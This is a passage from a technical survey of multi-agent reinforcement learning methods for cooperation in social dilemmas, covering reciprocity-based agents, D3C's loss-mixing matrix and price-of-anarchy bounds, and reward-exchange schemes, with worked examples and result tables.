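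The agent then plays slightly more cooperatively than its partner. Suppose two such agents start at 0 and add 0.05 to the level of cooperation they detect in each other. One moves to 0.05, the other sees this and moves to 0.10, and they continue until both cooperate fully. Against a constant defector, the agent stays near 0.05 and loses little. Wang and colleagues found that pairs reached full cooperation even when both began by defecting, in a version of Gathering and in a game where each player prefers a different fruit.

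In the fruit game, agents converged quickly because even a defector picks up its preferred fruit when it is nearby, which looks like cooperation. This helped when both agents were willing to cooperate, but it could also make a selfish partner seem more cooperative than it is. In Gathering, the detector relied mainly on how often the partner fired, much like Leibo and colleagues' hand-made measure. It might miss a partner that found another way to take more than its share.

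The detector also performed poorly with partners that changed policy often. In Gathering it took 50 states as input at a time, and each new output moved the agent's estimate only 2% of the way towards the new value. The estimate therefore needs about 34 outputs to move halfway, and the partner may have switched again by then.

Eccles and colleagues dispensed with separate cooperative and defecting policies. They trained selfish agents, which they call innovators, alongside imitators that receive an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator:

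r_int = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N is a niceness score that gives more weight to recent behaviour. An imitator loses reward for being either nicer or less nice than the innovator, so it retaliates when the innovator becomes selfish. The innovator then learns that if it acts selfishly, the imitator will soon do the same.

In the simpler version, metric matching, researchers write the niceness score by hand. In Coins it counts harmful pickups, and in Cleanup it counts how often an agent removes waste. Eccles and colleagues had no clear measure for Harvest, so they counted the other apples near each apple an agent took, up to three, and summed these counts. An agent that ate only isolated apples would score zero, as would one that ate nothing, although their effects on the group are opposite.

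The other version learns the score with a "niceness network", which estimates how much each of the innovator's actions changes the imitator's future reward. The imitator then applies the same network to its own behaviour, as if the two had swapped places. This requires no description of the game, but it needs access to the innovator's states and actions, and it works only if both agents have the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins, the network identified the harmful action without labels, giving taking the imitator's coin a score of about −0.35 and everything else a score close to zero.

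Both versions beat selfish training in Coins, but neither reached the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two very different policies, which gives a learning partner a clearer signal. Their method did well in five-player games where amTFT would be hard to use. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, both versions first overharvested and then recovered. Despite its faults, the hand-written score worked faster and better there than the learned one.

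The five-player results come from groups of one innovator and four imitators, so the researchers controlled most of each group. When Eccles and colleagues let several copies of a cooperative innovator from Cleanup continue learning without imitators, the copies soon became selfish again. The innovator had learned to cooperate only because the imitators responded to it.

### Learning both strategies from one's own reward

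amTFT agents learn their cooperative policy from the sum of both players' rewards, but a real partner may not disclose its rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the partner's reward with the agent's estimate of what it would receive in the partner's position.

The method needs to predict what the partner will do. One network summarises the history of play as a hidden state, and a second turns that state into a latent variable, a short list of numbers describing the partner's current behaviour. A third takes the latent variable, the state of the game and an action the agent is considering, and gives a probability for each of the partner's actions. Training rewards accurate predictions and discourages sudden changes in the latent variable.

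In the repeated matrix games that Morri and colleagues use, both players choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's action until the next round. They describe the model's prediction as the partner's response to the agent's action, but the model can only learn which actions tend to occur together after a given history. Two copies of the same agent may often make the same choice without either influencing the other.

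The agent also learns a Q-function, which estimates its long-term reward from any pair of actions. To score an action for the cooperative policy, it adds to this estimate α times the reward it would expect if it took the partner's predicted action and the partner took its own. For the defecting policy, it subtracts that amount instead. The table shows these scores for one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and α set to 1.

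| Agent's action | Cooperative score if the partner cooperates | Cooperative score if the partner defects | Defecting score if the partner cooperates | Defecting score if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| Defect | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

In a symmetric game with α at 1, the cooperative score is the sum of both players' rewards, so the agent recovers amTFT's objective without seeing its partner's reward. The defecting score is the agent's reward minus its partner's. This makes the defecting policy hostile rather than just selfish, since the agent will give up some of its own reward to reduce its partner's by more.

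The table also shows that the agent can't rely on the cooperative score alone, because that score favours cooperation even with a partner that is certain to defect. Morri and colleagues confirmed this by pairing a purely cooperative agent with one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

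The full agent therefore keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner, measured by the cooperative score. Good behaviour reduces the total, though never below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps and then resets the total to zero. Researchers set the threshold and the number of steps by hand, whereas amTFT calculates how long each punishment should last.

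Morri and colleagues tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although their combined payoff is highest when both name 10.

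When cooperative agents played copies of themselves, they reached the highest possible total in all three games, including versions where the two players had different payoffs. Six other algorithms did worse, including QMIX, which fell short in every game even though it trains on the total reward. Its failure is surprising in the prisoner's dilemma, where each switch to cooperation raises the total by 2 whatever the other player does. Morri and colleagues tuned every algorithm for each game, but this result suggests that the comparison may partly reflect how well QMIX was set up.

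The tests against PPO are more informative, because PPO agents failed to cooperate with each other. Morri and colleagues paired them with the switching agent, either using policies trained in advance or letting both agents learn at the same time.

| Game | Highest possible total | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
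| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

The improvement is large in the first two games, even without pre-training. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the gain with a learning agent is small compared with the variation between runs.

The method is less convincing in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid, where agents can also zap each other, which removes the target from play for five rounds. Purely cooperative agents playing copies of themselves earned the highest total reward of any algorithm and split it evenly. With a PPO partner, the total reward was 18 ± 5 for the purely cooperative agent, 16 ± 2 for the switching agent and 14 ± 5 for a second PPO agent. These ranges overlap and each comes from only five runs, but there is no sign that punishment helped. The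 switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. Its PPO partner did clean more, but agents can't clean while they are out of play. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching may be of limited use when the main difficulty is coordination.

Their agents also see the whole state of the game and both players' actions. The method requires the players to have the same available actions and the same ordering of payoffs, so it would not apply to a buyer and a seller, for example.

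### What each method takes from the designer

Of these methods, only metric matching needs a hand-written definition of cooperation. Most of the others derive one from rewards, but they need other information.

| Method | Source of the strategies or niceness score | What the agent observes during play | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Training on summed and selfish rewards | State and partner's actions | No accurate simulator, or several incompatible ways to cooperate |
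| Consequentialist cooperation | The same two kinds of training | Its own rewards | Short games, luck and lasting damage |
| Cooperation-degree detector | Training with different weights on the partner's reward | Recent states | Partners that switch quickly or defect in unfamiliar ways |
| GameDistill | Two clusters of recorded play | State | Delayed harm, unrewarded work, more than two strategies |
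| Metric matching | A score written for each game | The behaviour that the score counts | A poor score |
| Niceness network | The partner's effect on the agent's own reward | Partner's states and actions | Players with different roles |
| Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | The agent's own values with the roles reversed | State and both players' actions | Players with different roles, and games that depend on coordination |

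The first three require both players' rewards during training. These are easy to get in a simulator, where the designer has written them, and harder to get with a real partner whose goals are private. The niceness network and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation avoid the problem by assuming that the partner wants what the agent would want in its place. If the partner has unusual goals, an agent could harm it while trying to cooperate, or punish it for something that did no harm.

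Reciprocity has also succeeded most clearly with two players. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to pairs because each agent then knows who defected and whom to punish. In five-player Cleanup, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish one free-rider would also leave fewer apples for the other three, including any that had been cleaning. Their rewards would fall and, if they reciprocated too, they might stop cleaning as well.

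## How D3C derives cooperation from losses

D3C (decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise) changes the agents' goals. Each agent still runs an ordinary learning algorithm that minimises a single loss, but that loss can include part of the other agents' losses, and the agents adjust the proportions as they learn. A reciprocating agent, by contrast, leaves its partner's goals alone and tries to ensure that selfish behaviour doesn't benefit the partner.

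### The mixing matrix

The proportions form a table of weights, A, with one row and one column per agent. The entry A_ij is the share of agent i's loss that goes to agent j. Agent i sets row i, whose entries can't be negative and must sum to 1, so it decides how to divide its own loss among all the agents, including itself. It then trains on column i, which holds the shares that it keeps or receives:

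f_i^A = A_1i f_1 + A_2i f_2 + … + A_ni f_n

The table shows an example with three agents whose original losses are 10, 20 and 30. The weights in the first column come from Gemp and colleagues, and the rest are one way of completing the rows.

| | Share to agent 1 | Share to agent 2 | Share to agent 3 | Original loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's row** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent 2's row** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 20 |
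| **Agent 3's row** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 30 |
| **Loss the agent trains on** | 30 | 15 | 15 | Total: 60 |

Agent 1 trains on 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 30. The weights in its column sum to 1.7, which is allowed because only the rows have to sum to 1. The three mixed losses add up to 60, the same as the original losses. The totals match whenever each row sums to 1, because the sum of the mixed losses includes agent j's loss multiplied by each entry in row j, and those entries add up to 1.

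This property, called budget balance, ensures that any fall in the total of the mixed losses is an equal fall in the total of the original losses. Without it, agents could lower the price of anarchy by adding the same constant to every loss. The weights can't be negative, so mixing can't give an agent the goal of increasing another agent's loss.

Gemp and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which each agent chooses which losses to take on instead of where to send its own. It made little progress in their prisoner's dilemma, so they dropped it.

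Gemp and colleagues guarantee only budget balance exactly. They also wanted the mechanism to produce the best total outcome, be worth joining for each agent, and lead to an equilibrium. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, originally a result about trade between two parties, rules out having all four properties at once, so they aimed to satisfy the other three approximately.

### A two-agent example

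Suppose agent 1 chooses a number x₁, agent 2 chooses x₂, and their losses are

f₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²
f₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²

In the two-player form of the smooth prisoner's dilemma that Gemp and colleagues use, each agent chooses a number from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). An agent's loss is lowest when its own number is 0 and its partner's is 1. A selfish agent chooses 0 whatever its partner does, and when both agents are selfish, each has a loss of 1.

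Suppose each agent keeps a share a of its own loss and gives the remaining 1 − a to its partner, so that agent 1 trains on a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₂. The slope of this loss with respect to x₁ is 2a·x₁ + 2(1 − a)(x₁ − 1), which is zero at x₁ = 1 − a. Agent 2's calculation is the same, so each agent's original loss is then a² + (1 − a)².

| Weight on own loss (a) | Number each agent chooses | Each agent's original loss | Total loss ÷ lowest possible total |
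|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Giving away the first tenth of the weight achieves more than a third of the possible improvement. Below a = 0.5 the loss rises again, because each agent then gives up more than its partner gains.

The outcome at a = 0.5 is an equilibrium of the mixed game but not of the original one. An agent that went back to choosing 0 would cut its own loss from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise its partner's to 1.25. Cooperation therefore lasts only while the agents keep training on mixed losses.

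*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that more sharing can make the worst equilibrium worse, even when agents weight others' losses no more than their own. In its model, each player minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times everyone's total cost. If all players have the same α, this is equivalent to D3C with each other agent's loss weighted α times as much as one's own.

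In road networks like the one with four drivers, where travel time rises linearly with traffic, the worst-case price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for fully altruistic ones (α = 1). When n players split the cost of shared infrastructure, it is n/(1 − α). For ten players, it rises from 10 at α = 0 to 20 at α = 0.5, and grows without limit as α approaches 1. Altruism can make a bad arrangement stable when selfish players would abandon it, because a player that cares about the others may refuse to make the first move towards a better arrangement if that move alone would hurt the others.

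Altruism helps in some games. If each player chooses just one machine from a common set, and waiting times grow in proportion to use, the worst-case ratio falls from 1.33 to 1 as α rises. Chen and colleagues also find that their upper bound on the total loss at the best equilibrium in congestion games falls from twice the optimum to the optimum. Mixing losses can therefore make a good outcome stable while bad outcomes remain stable too.

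In a small example from Gemp and colleagues, two agents share their losses equally. Their combined loss is −1 for one pair of actions, −0.75 for another and 0 for the other two pairs. If they are at −0.75, either agent would raise the combined loss to 0 by changing its action alone. Agents that learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a policy slightly to lower the loss, can therefore settle at −0.75 and never reach −1.

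### Why the agents don't start with equal weights

If every weight is 1/n, all agents minimise the average loss, and the price of anarchy is 1 as long as that average has only one local minimum. Gemp and colleagues instead start each agent almost entirely on its own loss, so that an agent in a game without a dilemma has little reason to change its goal. They look for weights that minimise

price of anarchy of the mixed game + ν × (penalty for moving away from one's own loss)

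The penalty for agent i is −log A_ii, using the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the agent keeps its whole loss, 0.11 when it keeps 90%, and 0.69 when it keeps half. The number ν sets the penalty's weight.

The agents usually can't compute the price of anarchy, so D3C replaces it with something an agent can estimate while it learns.

### The price of anarchy over a single step

An agent that learns by gradient descent encounters only the policies along its learning path. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local price of anarchy over the straight line from the agents' current policies to their policies after the next learning step. It is the total loss at the worst equilibrium on that line divided by the lowest total loss on it.

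Suppose both agents in the example are at 0.3 and train selfishly with a step size Δt of 0.01. The slope of each agent's loss with respect to its own number is 0.6, so each moves from 0.3 to 0.294. An agent's own move lowers its loss by about 0.0036, but its partner's move raises it by about 0.0084, so each agent's loss rises from 0.58 to about 0.5849.

The lowest total loss on this line is at the start. The only equilibrium is at the end, because each agent prefers to move as far towards 0 as the line allows. The local price of anarchy is 0.5849/0.58, or about 1.008. It is close to 1 because the step is short, and above 1 because both agents end up worse off when they follow their own incentives.

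To turn the definition into a formula, Gemp and colleagues use a method from Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. Let C be the total cost in a game and C_i the cost to player i. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

The left side adds up the loss each player would incur by switching alone to its part of s* while the others stay at s. The inequality limits how much the others' behaviour can hurt a player that tries to do its part in a better outcome.

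A limit on the price of anarchy follows quickly if λ is positive and μ is less than 1. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the best outcome. No player gains by switching alone, so C(s) is no greater than the sum on the left, which is no greater than λC(s*) + μC(s). Rearranging gives

C(s) / C(s*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ)

Roughgarden shows that road networks with straight-line travel times are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so their price of anarchy is at most 2.5. The four-driver network is one of these, and its price of anarchy is about 1.23. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) makes the more general point that even the best smoothness limit for a whole class of games can be higher than the true worst case.

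D3C applies the inequality to a single learning step. Let x be the agents' policies before the step and x′ their policies afterwards. All losses here are mixed losses, and g_i is the slope of agent i's mixed loss with respect to its own policy. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Take x′ as the equilibrium and x as the better outcome. The left side of the inequality now adds up what each agent would lose if it alone went back to its old policy.
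2. Each agent moved in the direction that lowered its own loss, so going back alone would raise its loss again, by about Δt‖g_i‖². The left side is therefore about Σ [f_i(x′) + Δt‖g_i‖²].
3. Apply the inequality to each agent separately, which is enough to satisfy it for the group. Agent i's lowest possible value of λ/(1 − μ) is then f_i(x′)/f_i(x) + Δt‖g_i‖²/(M f_i(x)), or 1 if that is higher. M is the largest value the designer allows for 1 − μ.
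4. For a short step, f_i(x′)/f_i(x) is about 1 + Δt × d/dt log f_i(x), where d/dt log f_i is the rate at which the loss is growing as a proportion of its current size.

The result is

local price of anarchy ≤ the largest value, over all agents, of 1 + Δt · ReLU( d/dt log f_i + ‖g_i‖² / (M f_i) )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If M is very large, the last term disappears, and the limit depends only on the agent whose loss is growing fastest in proportion to its size. In the example, when M is 10, the formula gives about 1.009, and the actual value is about 1.008.

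Gemp and colleagues note that their final condition is necessary but not sufficient for a game to be smooth. It is still enough to bound the total loss. Since ‖g_i‖² can't be negative, we can drop it and rearrange to show that the total loss after the step is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the total before it.

The derivation assumes that every loss is positive and that each agent's loss has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning its slope can't change faster than a fixed rate as the policies change. The step size must also be small enough, because the derivation ignores effects that shrink with its square. Gemp and colleagues construct one simple game in which the bound is exact, but they don't claim it is close in general.

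A low local price of anarchy also doesn't mean that the whole game is efficient. Once the two selfish agents settle at 0, neither has a reason to move, so their losses stay constant. The local price of anarchy is then 1, although the global one is still 2.

### From the formula to a learning rule

The formula takes the largest value over all agents, which no agent could calculate alone. Gemp and colleagues replace the largest value with a sum, which is at least as large, and have each agent reduce its own term by changing its own row of A. This removes the need for a coordinator, but it is a further approximation because agent 1's row also affects how agent 2 behaves and what it loses, and agent 1 ignores the effect on agent 2's term.

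The logarithm causes a different problem, because losses can be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. In a game where agents collect apples, for example, an agent with a reward of 50 has a loss of −50. Adding a large constant would make the losses positive, but the size of the constant would then affect learning. A loss of 10 that rises by 1 per unit of time has a relative growth rate of 0.1. If the designer adds 990 to the loss, that rate falls to 0.001, although the game is the same.

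Gemp and colleagues therefore drop the logarithm and use the plain rate of change. They also replace the term containing ‖g_i‖² with a constant, ε. Leaving aside the penalty, each agent adjusts its row to reduce

ReLU( d/dt f_i^A + ε )

This would correspond to a price of anarchy defined as the difference between two totals rather than their ratio. Gemp and colleagues call this measure hypothetical and don't define it for whole games, so the rule their agents follow is modelled on the limit they proved but not derived exactly from it.

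With ε at 0, an agent changes its weights only while its mixed loss is rising. In the two-agent example, if both agents are at 0.3 and use the same weight a, each agent's loss changes at a rate of 1.6a − 1.12. At a = 1, it rises at a rate of 0.48. Lowering a slows the rise until a reaches 0.7, where the rate is zero and the agents stop changing their weights. They would stay at 0.3 with losses of 0.58, although they could reach losses of 0.5.

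A positive ε avoids this because the agent keeps adjusting its weights unless its loss is falling at a rate of at least ε. At a = 0.7, the expression inside ReLU is still positive, and lowering a reduces it. This remains true until both agents reach 0.5, where small changes in a have no effect. In this game, the agents therefore reach the best outcome with a small positive ε but can fall short of it with ε = 0.

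The rule uses the mixed loss, not the agent's original one. Gemp and colleagues also tried having agents choose weights to slow the rise of their original losses. This worked in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but failed with three, five and ten players.

To follow the slope exactly, an agent must calculate how its weights affect every agent's next step and how those steps affect its own loss, which requires the formulas for all the agents' losses. Gemp and colleagues use this exact version in their traffic network and prisoner's dilemma, where the formulas are known.

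### The resemblance to win-stay, lose-shift

An agent keeps its weights while its loss falls and changes them when its loss rises, a rule Gemp and colleagues sum up as "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift." They compare it with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for repeated games in which a player repeats its last move if the move did well and switches if it did badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after getting 3 or 4 and switches after getting 0 or 1. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the defector gets 4 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players would keep taking turns defecting.

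The strategy also has weaknesses. It continues to exploit a player that always cooperates, and it cooperates every other round against a player that always defects. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) argue in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* that players who learn by watching others can escape mutual defection and reach cooperation supported by win-stay, lose-shift. This requires that players give up little payoff by cooperating and that their observations leave them sufficiently uncertain about the strategy others are using.

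Staying after a win and shifting after a loss is attractive partly because it demands little of the player. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* contrasts it with the game's equilibrium strategy, which requires a player to use each move a third of the time over hundreds of rounds. The simpler strategy is more plausible for people with limited memory, but it also makes them predictable, so an opponent can beat them.

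D3C adapts win-stay, lose-shift to change an agent's weights instead of its moves, so it needs no move labelled as cooperation or defection. It also judges success by how an agent's loss is changing, whereas win-stay, lose-shift uses how good the last result was. With ε at 0, an agent keeps its weights if its loss is steady, even if that loss is very high, and changes them if its loss has begun to rise, even if it is still very low.

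*Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a related rule in which players aspire to a certain payoff, and only those who fall short of it try to adopt another strategy. In D3C, ε is similar, but it sets a required rate of improvement instead of a required payoff, so a high ε makes an agent hard to satisfy.

Because of these differences, evidence for win-stay, lose-shift doesn't automatically apply to D3C. A player with two moves can only switch to the other one, but an agent with a row of weights has to find a direction in which to change them. The exact version of D3C computes this direction from the slope, while in reinforcement learning the agent has to find it by trial and error.

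### The reinforcement-learning version

In Coins or Cleanup, an agent has no formula for its loss. It only observes the rewards it gets, so it tests small random changes to its weights. Leaving aside the penalty and some limits on the weights, each agent does the following:

1. It starts with a weight of 0.99 on itself and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the others.
2. It draws a random direction u, a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. To get trial weights, it multiplies each weight A_ij by e^(δu_j) and rescales the row to sum to 1.
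3. It draws a random trial length τ and keeps the trial weights for that many training steps, each of which is one episode in the published pseudocode.
4. During each episode, all agents act, broadcast their rewards and update their policies using the mixed rewards.
5. At the end of the trial, it compares its average return G with G_b, its average in the previous trial, and calculates s = ReLU((G_b − G)/τ + ε).
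6. It goes back to the weights it had before the trial, multiplies each one by e^(−ηsu_j) and rescales the row. It then begins a new trial.

In the gridworlds (Coins, Cleanup and a version of Harvest), δ is 0.1, η is 0.001, and trials last between 5 and 10 steps. Suppose an agent in Coins has weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and draws the direction (−0.6, 0.8). Its trial weights are about 0.9885 and 0.0115, so it gives its partner slightly more of its reward. If its average return then falls from 40 to 30 over a trial of 5 steps, and ε is 0, s is (40 − 30)/5 = 2. The agent moves its weights slightly in the opposite direction, towards keeping more of its reward. If its return had risen, s would have been 0 and the weights would have gone back to 0.99 and 0.01.

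A single trial is weak evidence about a set of weights. The return may have fallen because of luck, or because the partner was trying new weights at the same time. The policies also keep changing during the trial, and Gemp and colleagues have to assume that the comparison remains accurate enough anyway. The method therefore depends on useful changes adding up over many trials.

The pseudocode also doesn't specify whether the returns being compared come from an agent's original rewards or its mixed ones. The derivation calls for mixed rewards, and using original losses failed in the larger prisoner's dilemmas.

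At each step, every agent broadcasts its reward, but not its observations, actions or neural network parameters. To calculate its mixed reward, an agent also needs to know what share of each other agent's reward it receives. The others can send it these shares, or send their rewards already multiplied by them.

In a group of five, each agent sends its reward to the other four at every step, so a 1,000-step episode requires 20,000 messages. The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Gemp and colleagues suggest that agents in large groups could send fewer messages by sharing rewards with only a few agents or with a random sample, but they leave this to future work.

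### What happens when ε is 100

Gemp and colleagues describe an agent that leaves its weights alone unless its loss rises during a trial. This description is accurate when ε is 0. They use that setting in Trust-Your-Brother, a small game in which a predator chases two agents around a table. In the gridworlds they set ε to 100, which practically removes the part of the rule that leaves the weights alone.

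An agent keeps its weights only if s is 0, which requires G − G_b to be at least ετ. With ε at 100 and τ between 5 and 10, its average return would have to rise by 500 to 1,000 from one trial to the next.

An agent's return can't rise by 500 in Coins. An agent can pick up at most one coin per step, and returns are discounted by 0.98, so even an agent that picked up a coin at every step would have a return of no more than 50. An agent whose partner took one of its coins at every step would have a return of no less than −100. The largest possible improvement is therefore 150, and mixed rewards could at most double it. In Cleanup, eating more apples couldn't produce a rise of 500 either.

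The agents therefore change their weights after almost every trial, whether their returns went up or down. The table shows what happens after a 10-step trial, where the step size is η × s.

| Change in average return | s with ε = 0 | Step size with ε = 0 | s with ε = 100 | Step size with ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20 | 2 | 0.002 | 102 | 0.102 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.100 |
| Rises by 20 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0.098 |

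With ε at 100, the agent always moves opposite to the direction it just tried, by about the same distance. Its return makes only a 2% difference to the step size.

The rule can still learn because the trial directions are random. Each direction is as likely as its opposite, so the constant part of the steps tends to cancel out over many trials. But the agent moves slightly further away from directions that lowered its return than from those that raised it, so on average it drifts towards weights that improve its return. This is a standard form of random search. It uses improvements, which the rule with ε at 0 ignores, as well as declines, but it is no longer "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift".

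The high setting probably helps in practice. With ε at 0 and a learning rate η of 0.001, a fall of 20 over a 10-step trial would move an agent's starting weights of 0.99 and 0.01 by at most about 0.00003. Agents that began almost completely selfish could therefore take a very long time to change.

The drawback is that the weights move a lot at random. In a two-agent game, the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's weight on itself and its weight on its partner starts at about 4.6 and is 0 when the weights are equal. Random steps of 0.1 would typically move it by about 1 after 100 trials and by about 4.6 after 2,100 trials, or roughly 16,000 episodes. An agent could therefore end up sharing much of its reward even if its returns had no influence on its weights. Comparing D3C with agents whose weights drift at random would show how much the returns contribute.

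Two other settings weaken the pull towards an agent's original goal. The penalty for moving away from one's own loss has a ν of at most 0.00001, which is negligible beside an s of about 100. The algorithm stops the logarithm of any weight from falling below −5, or a weight of about 0.0067. In a group of five, an agent starts with a weight of 0.0025 on each of the others, so the first update raises those weights to nearly 0.0067 and lowers its weight on itself from 0.99 to about 0.97, whatever happened to its return.

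## Other ways to change what agents are rewarded for

D3C agents learn how much of their losses to share. Most other methods leave that choice to the designer or change rewards in another way, such as penalizing inequality or transferring reward from one agent to another. These methods usually work with rewards instead of losses.

### Fixing the shares in advance

The simplest method mixes each agent's reward with the team's average reward, r̄, in fixed proportions:

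r_i′ = (1 − τ)r_i + τr̄

OpenAI used this kind of mixture to train OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, and called the weight τ "team spirit". OpenAI raised τ during training, so the agents learned basic skills mainly from their own rewards before they learned to play for the team.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses an equivalent mixture called reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so agent i trains on

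r_i′ = s·r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

This is D3C's mixing matrix with s in every diagonal cell and equal weights everywhere else. It is budget-balanced and needs no action labels, and the designer chooses only one number, s. The agents are selfish at s = 1 and all train on the average reward at s = 1/n.

### How much do agents need to share?

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while still doing better by cooperating, whatever the other agents do. In an example prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and when one agent exploits a cooperator, the exploiter gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

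- **If the partner cooperates**, cooperating earns 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and defecting earns 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s. Cooperation pays if s is at most 0.6.
- **If the partner defects**, cooperating earns 0s + 5(1 − s), and defecting earns 1. Cooperation pays if s is at most 0.8.

Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6 and each player must give away at least 40% of its reward. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, both limits would be 0.75 and each player would need to give away only 25%.

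Some games have a separate threshold for each degree of cooperation. Suppose five players have $1 each and can pay any part of it into a fund. The fund multiplies the first 50 cents of each player's contribution by 4 and the rest by 2, and the players divide the total equally. Each dollar multiplied by k returns k/5 dollars to every player, so after reward exchange the contributor gains k/5 − s per dollar. Players therefore contribute the first 50 cents if s is below 0.8, but contribute the full dollar only if s is below 0.4.

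A Markov game has no payoff table to solve, so the researchers estimate the level by training agents:

1. They train one agent alone and then add players until the group is complete, with every agent learning from its own reward.
2. They lower s in stages and keep training the same agents for 9,000 episodes at each stage.
3. They take the largest s at which the group's total reward is not significantly worse than the best total they measured.

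Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, so if they switch to cooperating, the result probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. The formal definition of the level requires sets of cooperative and defecting policies, but the estimate uses only total rewards.

The table shows the average totals near the threshold for groups of seven agents.

| Share kept (s) | Weight on own reward relative to each other agent's | Total in Commons Harvest | Total in Clean Up |
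|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 1.67 | 524 | 4,289 |

The researchers estimated the level at between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up, so agents had to give away about 70% or more of their rewards. Because that amount was split among six other agents, each agent still gave its own reward at least twice as much weight as any other agent's.

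The Harvest threshold is clear, since the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The Clean Up threshold is less certain. It comes from five training runs, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.25 had a p-value of 0.06. The researchers counted anything below 0.1 as significant, but the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have put the threshold one step higher.

The highest total reward a group learns to reach may also be far below the highest possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared their rewards collected fewer apples in total than one agent collected alone. With rewards shared equally, all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the others waited in an empty corner.

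The value of s at which agents learn to cooperate also depends on their earlier training. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never been part of a selfish group, learned to cooperate with s slightly above the estimated level, although they took longer. The estimate therefore measures how much sharing agents need to escape a selfish outcome, which can be more than they need to avoid one.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing didn't help. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green mushrooms later benefits when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better with green than with red. Agents that started directly in the five-player game didn't discover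 this and ate almost only red mushrooms, so their low scores came from a failure to learn rather than from the social dilemma that the point values suggest.

### Why sharing everything can make learning harder

Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange in all nine SocialJax environments. They measure sharing as the ratio of an agent's weight on each other agent's reward to its weight on its own. A ratio of 0 means no sharing, and a ratio of 1 means all agents train on a common reward. The table shows average returns in six of the environments.

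| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
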